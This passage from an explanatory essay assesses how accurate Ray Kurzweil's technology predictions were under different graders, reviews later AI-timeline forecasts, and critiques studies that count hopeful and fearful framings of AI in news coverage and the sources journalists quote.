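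The complaint is sound, since eight predictions picked by a journalist cannot give a success rate for 147. Kurzweil's defences of individual predictions are more mixed. In his letter to *Newsweek* he admitted that deaf people did not yet commonly use portable machines to turn speech into text. On supercomputers, he replied that IBM was already building a 20-quadrillion machine, due to start running in 2012. Both men had a point, because a number that doubles every year grows twentyfold in a little over four years, so a forecast with a date only a few years off can be wrong about the quantity by a factor of twenty.

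Rennie made a more basic objection in IEEE Spectrum, that many of the predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. In a talk in February 2005, Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the environment. This was literally false. Read loosely, it meant that phones and other small devices would do much of a computer's work, but that was already true when he said it, because Treo and BlackBerry smartphones had gone on sale in 2002.

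Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil reads some of his own predictions literally and others loosely. When critics doubted his forecast of displays that project images into the eye, Kurzweil answered that a few existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", but he defended that forecast by arguing for a loose reading of "commonly". Rennie cited a market survey projecting that even in 2015 such chips would have only about 6 percent of the market for non-memory chips. Yet Kurzweil quotes a similar 6 percent forecast for 2015 to defend his claim that the chips were already common in 2009.

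### One prediction, two grades

*Newsweek* marked Kurzweil's prediction about wearable computers false, but Kurzweil marked it correct. He had predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as watches, rings and earrings.

| Words in the prediction | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Personal computers" | Any device with a processor that serves one person, including a music player or hearing aid | A machine that runs many kinds of software for its owner |
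| "Commonly" | Easy to find in shops | Part of ordinary people's daily lives |
| "Embedded in" | Carried in a pocket or clipped to a sleeve | Built into the garment or ring |
| Grade for 2009 | Correct | False |

Kurzweil's evidence supports a generous reading of his prediction. He points to iPods worn on sleeves, a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, and a market estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009. His best example is an Adidas running shoe with a microprocessor embedded in the sole, though few people would call the shoe a personal computer.

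A grader could also call the whole prediction "weakly true", since the part about sizes and shapes was plainly right. The strict reading seems closer to what a reader in 1999 would have pictured, because Kurzweil mentioned rings and earrings.

### The volunteer gradings

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted people with no stake in the result to score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who took the statements in random order and marked them true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Everyone marked at least ten, and one volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, marked all 172. Of the 531 marks, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false.

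Armstrong had told the volunteers to accept any prediction that came true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil most of the extra time that "essentially correct" allows. They still gave him only about half the score he gave himself. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, rating 30 percent of the predictions true and 57 percent false, but those graders did not assess them in random order.

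Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers giving about 3,000 marks to 105 statements. Roughly a quarter were true or weakly true, and half were false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality and all rated false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue.

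The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of several famous futurists in 2022. He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found that 7 percent were accurate.

| Who graded | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
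| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The volunteers may have been too harsh. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that graders often do not know how far the newest technology has spread, while Kurzweil tends to overestimate this. The reader proposed showing the graders Kurzweil's arguments to see whether they changed their marks. But self-assessment has an obvious bias too, and the score Kurzweil gave himself is not unusual. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reviewed his own forecasts from the 1990s and judged 88 percent of them correct (66 percent) or essentially correct (22 percent).

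### How surprising were the hits?

In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told his graders to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so a forecast that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. This keeps the grading simple but rewards safe predictions, so even a perfectly fair hit rate would not measure Kurzweil's skill.

Suppose one forecaster makes ten predictions that informed people consider 90 percent likely each, and eight come true. Those people would have expected nine, so 80 percent is slightly disappointing. Another makes ten predictions that the same people consider 10 percent likely each, and four come true. That score is only 40 percent, but it is four times what they expected. Luu found that the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent mainly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

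The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the main part of his forecast had failed. Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If computers get faster, then laptops, supercomputers and speech recognition all improve, so one correct idea counts as several correct predictions.

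It is hard to judge in hindsight how surprising a prediction was. Lyons asked who had *not* expected the internet to catch on, and Kurzweil replied in his letter, "virtually everyone". Rennie's history in IEEE Spectrum doesn't fully support either of them. France began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network in 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. But the *New York Times* reported that year that in the United States the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory". Kurzweil was right about an online society when some Americans had given up on the idea, though he did not invent it.

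Kurzweil's predictions would best be compared with what other people expected in 1999. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right, but one reader's notes would be weak evidence. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems about right for the predictions for 2009, many of which were quite specific, though nobody has measured how well an informed contemporary would have done.

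### Public ledgers of AI predictions

Forecasters can prevent many of these disputes by wording their predictions carefully. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) graded predictions he had made five years earlier. He had dated each one in a fixed form: "by" a certain date, "no earlier than" a certain date, or not before 2050. Brooks still grades himself, but if he predicts something "by 2018" and it happens in 2019, he cannot call the prediction essentially correct.

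Other people now grade AI forecasts in public. The September issue of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven forecasts, five of them settled. The only hit was the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. A forecast that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 was marked "on track". The editors choose the "loudest" predictions, so one hit in five is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts in general.

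The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only failed and open predictions, not ones that came true. Its editors mark Vinge's forecast as false because he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years of 1993. In the same paper, however, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived after 2030. The editors also list Kurzweil as having predicted that computers would routinely pass the Turing test in 2019, although he says he has consistently given 2029 as the date for a first pass.

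### The 2029 forecast at the end of 2026

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for a machine passing the Turing test used to be an outlier. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that most people now expected it earlier than he did, and that it probably would happen sooner. He kept the date anyway, and in September 2026 the Hungarian news story *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu) reported that he still held to it.

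By then several prominent forecasters expected advanced AI sooner than Kurzweil did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development substantially. The update gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used Good's term and described the update as forecasting an intelligence explosion starting in 2027.

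Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Shane Legg thinks "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, is more likely than not before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI that knows only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. He expects AGI within two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). The AI Forecast Ledger still lists his older forecast of five to ten years.

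The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are about different events. Kurzweil's bet is about a conversation under rules he and Kapor negotiated, so he could win it years before a machine met Hassabis's standard. Erdil could accept 2029 for the Turing test and still expect full automation in 2040. Allowing for these differences, Kurzweil's date now falls within or after the range that several leading forecasters give, and he deserves credit for choosing it so early.

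He was less right about how AI would develop, since today's language models learned mostly from text, not brain scans. The new forecasts also don't support his failed predictions about virtual reality, and they offer little support for the microscopic robots in his vision of 2045. One reader who had graded earlier predictions thought Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology. His record on ageing fits that pattern. Luu points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human lifespans every year, and that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

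### The 86 percent in the news

Of five news stories that give the 86 percent figure, a small and unsystematic sample, only two attribute it to Kurzweil. In *Fortune* he states it himself, and Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017) uses the words "Kurzweil claims". Even readers of those two stories could not tell that he had graded his own predictions. The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* uses the phrase "has been rated 86 per cent accurate", which suggests an outside judge. ScienceAlert and Greek Reporter state the figure as fact.

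Some of the wording passed from one writer to another. An article on trends for 2013, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, said that "fully 115 of them have turned out to be correct". Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, used nearly the same sentence and called the accuracy "stunning". He cited the Wikipedia list that Luu later graded as 7 percent accurate. Despite its headline, his newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* discloses that the figure comes from Kurzweil's own 2010 report.

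Reporters also applied the figure to predictions that Kurzweil had not counted. ScienceAlert gave the fall of the Soviet Union, the growth of the internet and the computer chess champion as examples of the 86 percent. All three come from Kurzweil's 1990 book, while the 147 predictions come from his 1999 book. Greek Reporter used the figure to support a claim that people will achieve immortality by 2030. But the score covers only predictions for 2009, and when Armstrong's volunteers graded the same book's predictions for 2019, they found many more failures. Most of these stories would have been accurate if they had said that the figure was Kurzweil's own count for 2009.

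## What counts of AI news coverage show

The Kurzweil profiles are unusual, because most AI news is about companies, products and government policy. Researchers have sorted large samples of this news to count how many articles promise progress and how many warn of disaster. Some conclude that the coverage is mostly uncritical publicity for the technology industry, and others that it is alarmist. Both groups have data to support them, because the tone depends on the year, the newspaper and whether researchers read whole articles or only headlines. Human extinction appears in a small minority of articles in the samples where researchers looked for it.

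### How researchers sample and code the news

A content analysis begins with a choice of outlets, dates and search terms. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched five newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018. They found 2,485 articles and drew a random sample of 399, in which each newspaper and each year had the same share as in the full set. The sample therefore represents those articles fairly, but the *New York Times*, which published most of them, largely determines the result. The *New York Post* hardly affects it, because it published only 14 of the articles.

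The search rule affects the results as much as the choice of newspapers does. Chuan and colleagues accepted any article that mentioned AI, and 29 percent of their sample discussed neither a risk nor a benefit. *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis by Obozintsev (2018), included only stories with the term in the headline or opening. That rule excludes passing mentions, but it also excludes a long article on the future of work that first mentions AI halfway through. The search returned 632 stories from 2007 to 2017, and Obozintsev coded a random tenth of them. The database returned no Fox News or MSNBC transcripts, so six CNN segments represented all of cable television.

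Researchers write their own rules for each category, so two studies can use the same label for different things. Obozintsev used Nisbet's broad Pandora's box frame. Chuan and colleagues used "Pandora's box" only for risks that nobody can foresee, and put runaway technology and threats to human existence in separate categories, so the two studies' Pandora's box counts measure different things. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) proposes a standard set of categories for news about new technologies, within which researchers could still define frames for their own topics.

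Researchers also have to decide how much text to code at once. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, started with more than three million *New York Times* articles published since 1986. They selected the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and for each paragraph they paid three online workers 15 cents each to code it. Paragraphs were a sensible compromise because a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it", and someone who codes a whole article can easily miss a relevant passage.

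The three workers often disagreed, so the researchers had to choose how many votes a paragraph needed to be counted. They tested the options on one concern, military uses of AI, by rereading every paragraph that at least one worker had marked.

| Votes required | Marked paragraphs that really express the concern | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

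The 100 percent in the first row is true by definition, because the researchers did not reread paragraphs that none of the three workers had flagged. They accepted a label if even one worker voted for it, since stricter rules would have discarded much of the evidence on rare concerns. As a result, about one in five of the military labels was wrong. They did not run the same test for the fear of losing control of AI, which workers found only 231 times in thirty years of coverage.

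### Why 90 percent agreement can be weak

If two people apply the same rules to the same articles and get different answers, the count depends on who did the coding. Researchers therefore have two or more coders code the same sample of articles separately, then compare the results. Percentage agreement can be misleading when a frame is rare.

Suppose two coders read 100 articles and look for the Pandora's box frame.

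| | Second coder: present | Second coder: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: present | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| First coder: absent | 5 | 84 | 89 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 articles, but chance alone would give about 80.4 percent agreement because each coder marked the frame in only 11 articles. If they had placed those marks at random, both would have said "present" for about 1.2 percent of articles (0.11 × 0.11) and "absent" for about 79.2 percent (0.89 × 0.89).

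Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

These coders' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. At least one coder saw the frame in 16 articles, but both saw it in only 6 of those. If the frame had been common, with both coders marking it present in 45 articles and absent in 45, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

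Obozintsev ran into this problem. A second coder checked a fifth of the 64 stories, about 13, and the two agreed more than 80 percent of the time on the Pandora's box frame. But kappa was low, and Obozintsev acknowledges that the agreement may owe more to chance than to a shared understanding of the frame. With so few stories, changing one coding decision could also change kappa a lot. The coders did much better on the social progress frame, so the thesis is more reliable on hopeful coverage than on fearful coverage.

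### American newspapers before ChatGPT

Hopeful articles outnumbered fearful ones in most American counts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic articles in the *Times* over the thirty years they studied. AI coverage fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, with increases in both kinds of article. They could not say what caused the rise, which followed a revival of neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, and a front-page story about a scientists' meeting on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so the study may partly have measured publicity he helped create.

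Particular worries changed more than the general mood. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Reporters also wrote more about AI taking jobs and less about AI making work easier. The earlier worry, that AI was making too little progress, peaked in 1988 as the industry failed to deliver what it had promised.

Fast and Horvitz's study has "public perception" in its title, but its data are newspaper paragraphs. They treated the *Times* as a stand-in for public opinion and checked that assumption against comments on Reddit, a discussion site, where mentions of losing control of AI followed a similar course between 2010 and 2015. This is some evidence that the trend was not limited to one newspaper. It doesn't show that the articles worried anyone, since journalists and Reddit users could have been reacting to the same events.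 Chuan and colleagues were more careful on this point and stated that they did not assume coverage causes opinion.

Their own sample was more balanced. About 53 percent of articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI, 48 percent mentioned at least one risk, and a quarter mentioned both. More than a third of articles were mainly about business, and these tended to mention benefits without risks. The share of articles that mentioned ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018, though most of them raised a general question about privacy or misuse without discussing it further.

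Obozintsev found the social progress frame in 43 of the 64 stories, or 67 percent (the thesis misprints this as 57 percent), and the Pandora's box frame in 21, or 33 percent. A story could use both. Nine stories mentioned fictional machines, most often the Terminator and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and five of those nine used the Pandora's box frame. One *Times* article mentioned HAL while discussing the singularity, which suggests that a brief reference to a film can make an abstract forecast vivid but also make it sound like fiction.

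*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), the most detailed count of American coverage, examined 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 percent. But nearly half the articles came from the *Journal*, which is written for business readers and was much more positive than the other two. In the *Times* and the *Post* combined, drawbacks dominated in 50 articles and benefits in 37, so the overall positive balance depends on including the *Journal*.

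Few of the 208 articles made grand promises. Reporters more often wrote that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, as when the *Times* described IBM's faded ambitions for Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. More than half of the articles mentioned something AI did badly, and nine in ten were mainly about the present. Enthusiastic language was usually limited to a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry. Only five articles raised the fear of mass unemployment.

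### Machines that outperform doctors

Exaggeration is easier to find in coverage of a narrower subject, AI in medicine. In *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri (2022) collected 365 articles on the subject from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Telegraph*, published between 1980 and October 2019. They found that the coverage tended to present AI systems as better than human experts and, more recently, to describe the systems as if they were people.

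The first of these habits goes back to at least 1984, when the *Journal* described Puff, a program that diagnosed lung disease, and quoted a doctor who had helped design it as saying that a computer was much more consistent than a person. In the 1990s the same newspaper reported that a computer "brain" had outperformed doctors at diagnosing heart attacks, under a headline that described a competition between doctor and machine. The program had done better in the experiment, but the scientific paper behind the story described it as a tool for doctors and said only that it "may be a valuable aid".

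For the years up to 2014, Bunz and Braghieri chose just 11 of 169 articles to analyse, so their evidence for that period comes from close reading. They also say their choice of newspapers does not represent the whole press. This early evidence concerns systems that do one medical task, so a newspaper could regularly exaggerate in this way without mentioning superintelligence.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles that popular English-language news sites published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in the articles, and journalists linked AI more closely with dangers and risks.

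Danger was the most common theme in British headlines from the same months. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 headlines from January to May 2023 into themes that they developed as they read. "Impending Danger" included 248 headlines, or 37 percent. Another 26 percent explained a product or an update, 13 percent described something useful that AI could do, and 11 percent reported a failure or misuse. The share of headlines about danger differed little between the left-leaning *Guardian* (32 percent) and the right-leaning *Telegraph* (34 percent). It was highest in the *Daily Star*, a tabloid, at 50 percent.

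"Impending Danger" is a broad category. Its examples include a warning from Elon Musk about "annihilation" and a forecast that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk. The 37 percent therefore covers alarming headlines of every kind, not only predictions of human extinction.

Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen compared AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three newspapers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but its consequences as uncertain, and likened it to nuclear weapons or climate change. In *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of the work, the researchers reject the idea that journalists simply hyped AI. One of them, João Magalhães, still blames journalists for helping large technology companies, because readers who think a technology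 is inevitable have little reason to ask whether to accept it. A tally of positive and negative articles would not show this, since both kinds can present AI as inevitable.

Coverage in Chile seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Bucchi and colleagues used software to group 1,466 articles from six Chilean news sites by words that tended to occur together, and concluded that coverage had moved from concern to optimism after ChatGPT. Before 2023, the largest groups were about human identity and creativity, laws to control AI, and the replacement of workers. Later groups included one about medical advances and another of upbeat articles that described progress without mentioning risks.

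Their data support a weaker conclusion. The largest group after ChatGPT was about the limits of knowledge and bans on the chatbot, and its articles contained more words of sadness and anger, and fewer of joy and trust, than the others. The wholly uncritical group was third, and the two larger groups together made up 77 percent of articles. The emotion scores are also rough, because the software counts words regardless of what they refer to. The researchers suspect that the anger and disgust it found in medical stories came from the names of diseases.

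An earlier study of the Chilean press by Valderrama and colleagues found no significant change in topics between 2008 and 2023. Bucchi and colleagues think their results differ because they used six news sites instead of four and took only articles with AI in the headline. The choice of sample may therefore determine whether the news appears to have changed, even within one country.

### How often the news mentions extinction

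Most of these studies measure the tone of AI news in general, so they reveal little about superintelligence. The best figure for extinction comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The study covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk from AI and to categorize those harms. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of the 16,312, or roughly 1,180 articles, which is less than 3 percent of the whole sample.

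Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 51 percent of the articles about harm, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination, in 33 percent. Environmental damage, at 1.9 percent, got much less attention than extinction. Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent). European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned them most often, at 9 percent, and African outlets least often.

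These percentages are less exact than they look. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 descriptions of harm by hand and agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on a kappa-like scale). GPT-4o's labels matched theirs much less closely. The researchers dropped the categories in which it found fewer than 70 percent of the cases they had. In some of the remaining categories, more than a third of its labels still differed from theirs, although they judged many of those labels defensible. The researchers also could not retrieve most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the sample leans toward free news sites. The true share of these articles that were about extinction could plausibly be 5 or 10 percent, but it is very unlikely to be half.

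*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second count by the same team, uses different categories. One of them covers both dangerous capabilities and the failures and limitations of AI systems, and it appeared in 20 percent of the American articles about harm. Because the category includes ordinary complaints about unreliable chatbots, this figure does not measure how many articles warned of catastrophe. The researchers noticed that left-wing outlets in this category mostly wrote about weaknesses such as guardrails that are easy to break, while right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. They give examples of this contrast but do not count it.

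Extinction was also a minor topic in older samples. Chuan and colleagues classed "threat" as the main topic of 34 of their 399 articles. Newspapers described dangers to human existence more vaguely than job losses, privacy or misuse, for which a reporter can usually find a real case. In coverage from the year before ChatGPT, Vicsek and colleagues found only a few articles that mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and journalists who used them tended to criticise the ideas as unrealistic.

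Other researchers have closely read selected articles about advanced AI without counting how common such articles are. Horvathova studied how British news portrays AI as an existential risk and how it draws on science fiction. Jones (2015), in *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, examined how four newspapers in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada presented the risk of machines that exceed human intelligence, and identified frames of competition, nature and artifice. Jones wrote that recent reporting had shifted from existing AI to the prospect of general AI. Given the counts, this is doubtful as a description of AI news as a whole, though it may have been a fair impression for someone reading about the singularity.

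Both of the Allaham team's samples end in October 2024. In November 2026, *VentureBeat* asked in a headline whether the singularity had arrived, so a share measured from 2022 to 2024 may be much too low for today's coverage.

### Hype or alarm?

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, argues that the press is too kind to AI. He cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60 percent of British AI articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. He also cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that treated AI as an economic matter. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt instead describes an "AI panic" in which journalists put claims about extinction first because frightening news attracts attention. Nielsen accepts that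 such stories exist but thinks they are the exception.

| Study | What the researchers coded | Period | Hopeful | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times* paragraphs | 1986–2016 | Two to three times as many optimistic articles | Far fewer pessimistic ones |
| Obozintsev | Three US newspapers and CNN | 2007–2017 | 67% social progress | 33% Pandora's box |
| Chuan and colleagues | Whole articles, five US newspapers | 2009–2018 | 53% mention a benefit | 48% mention a risk |
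| Vicsek and colleagues | Whole articles, three US newspapers | 2021–2022 | 46% mainly benefits | 37% mainly costs |
| Roe and Perkins | UK headlines | January–May 2023 | 13% useful abilities | 37% impending danger |

Timing explains part of the conflict. Nielsen points out that most of his evidence predates the boom in generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. The most negative count in the table is from the months just after the boom began. Coverage may not have become more negative everywhere, however. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies that found more emphasis on risk after ChatGPT, but also a preprint that found positive coverage still dominant.

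Tone also varies by outlet. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* ran twice as many mainly positive articles as mainly negative ones, while the ratio at the *Washington Post* was roughly the reverse. Radio and television may be more negative than print. Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative* reports that Be Broadcast, a public relations firm, analyzed more than 80,000 British broadcast segments and found an overwhelmingly negative view of AI. The firm has a commercial interest in making broadcasting seem important, so its result deserves less weight than the academic counts.

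The British study also differs from the American ones in using only headlines. A headline has room for one idea and must attract attention, so it often carries the story's most dramatic point. One headline in the danger theme combines Musk's warning of annihilation with the news that he is launching a rival chatbot. Someone coding the whole article might well have recorded a business story with a benefit and a risk. No study in the table coded both the headlines and the full text of the same articles, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 2022 and 2023 is a real change in the news. However, Ryazanov and colleagues found a tenfold rise in attention and a closer link with danger in sentences taken from articles, which suggests that at least some of the change is real.

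The two sides also use the word "hype" differently. Vicsek and colleagues reserve it for very enthusiastic claims made while coverage is growing, but they note that other scholars include predictions of doom. Under the wider definition, a story about AI soon being able to wipe out humanity is both hype and alarm, because it frightens readers and repeats a very large claim about the technology uncritically. Goode observes that hopeful and fearful prophets both treat superintelligence as inevitable, and reporters do too.

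Nielsen is mostly right about coverage of AI in general before ChatGPT, and the alarm that Weiss-Blatt describes is easy to find in 2023 headlines. Neither description fits coverage of superintelligence well, because ordinary AI news mentioned it so rarely. A rare subject can still become familiar if total coverage grows. If 10 of 200 articles mention extinction one year and 60 of 2,000 do the next, the share falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, but readers have six times as many chances to come across the idea.

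A count of news articles doesn't show who read them or how they affected readers. It gives a *Time* cover story the same weight as a short item that almost nobody opened.

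## Famous voices in AI news and their influence

Journalists who write about AI quote business people more than anyone else, and they repeatedly quote the same few researchers. Most of the famous warnings about superintelligence first came from a different group. Between 2014 and 2018 the best-known speakers were a physicist and two businessmen, and since 2023 they have been AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. There is fairly good evidence that these people influenced news coverage and official statements, but much less evidence that their fame changed public opinion.

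### Whom journalists quote

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That was nearly twice the share for academics and six times the share for government. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, appeared in 12 percent of the articles. This count includes every mention of him, so some of those articles may have been about self-driving cars rather than his warnings about AI.

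The institute later described the same 33 percent as the share of "unique sources" who came from industry, which is a different measure. If forty articles quote one chief executive, that person counts forty times in a tally of articles but only once in a tally of unique sources. The second measure therefore does not show how often readers hear from the most quoted people.

The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) examined how often news outlets mention the same AI specialists. It listed the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in each of Britain and the United States, then counted their mentions in 34 British and 80 American outlets between September 1980 and September 2019. In each country, ten people received at least 70 percent of the mentions, while more than half of the specialists received none. Specialists whom other academics cited more often did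 not get significantly more attention from journalists.

Ties to industry predicted news mentions much better. The 16 percent of scholars who had such ties received 64.8 percent of the mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. In the researchers' statistical model, industry ties were associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, with wide uncertainty. Just twelve people accounted for 64 percent of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties, so these estimates depend heavily on a few unusual careers. It is also unclear whether the ties or the fame came first. Company press offices may get their scientists into the news, but companies may also hire scientists who are already famous.

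British technology journalists told the researchers how a few names come to dominate the news. One said that reporters who find someone with "a plausible manner" tend to keep using them for too long. A tabloid reporter admitted to rewording quotes from other outlets' articles, so a scientist can appear in several stories after giving one interview. *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a blog post, describes a similar process on social media as the "Paris Hilton effect", in which being famous makes people more famous. The post also criticizes the outsize coverage of futurists, whose most popular ideas are often too vague to test.

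Canadian journalists also relied on a few computer scientists. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) analyzes newspapers from 2012 to 2021. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. The most-cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. The paper objects that scientists like Bengio promote AI in interviews and have a professional stake in its success. Bengio later signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and became one of the technology's best-known critics.

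The most recent count of sources covers the *New York Times* from January to March 2024. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67 percent of the people the newspaper quoted, and 61 percent of those it mentioned, worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 percent of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat does not say how many articles the sample contained, and a story about a company's new product will naturally quote the company. It is harder to excuse reporters for calling company employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

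### Hawking, Musk and Gates

The best-known modern warnings about superintelligence began in 2014, the year Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. In April, Hawking, fellow physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, wrote an article about the danger. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), which includes a timeline of such warnings, credits the article with drawing much attention to the issue. In October, Musk said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In December, the *Guardian* reported Hawking's view that AI could end the human race. Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

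Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was more measured. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) quotes him as being "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He said machines would first do many jobs for people, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought the machines' intelligence would become a concern a few decades after that. A reporter who quoted only his statement of concern would make the danger sound much closer than Gates did.

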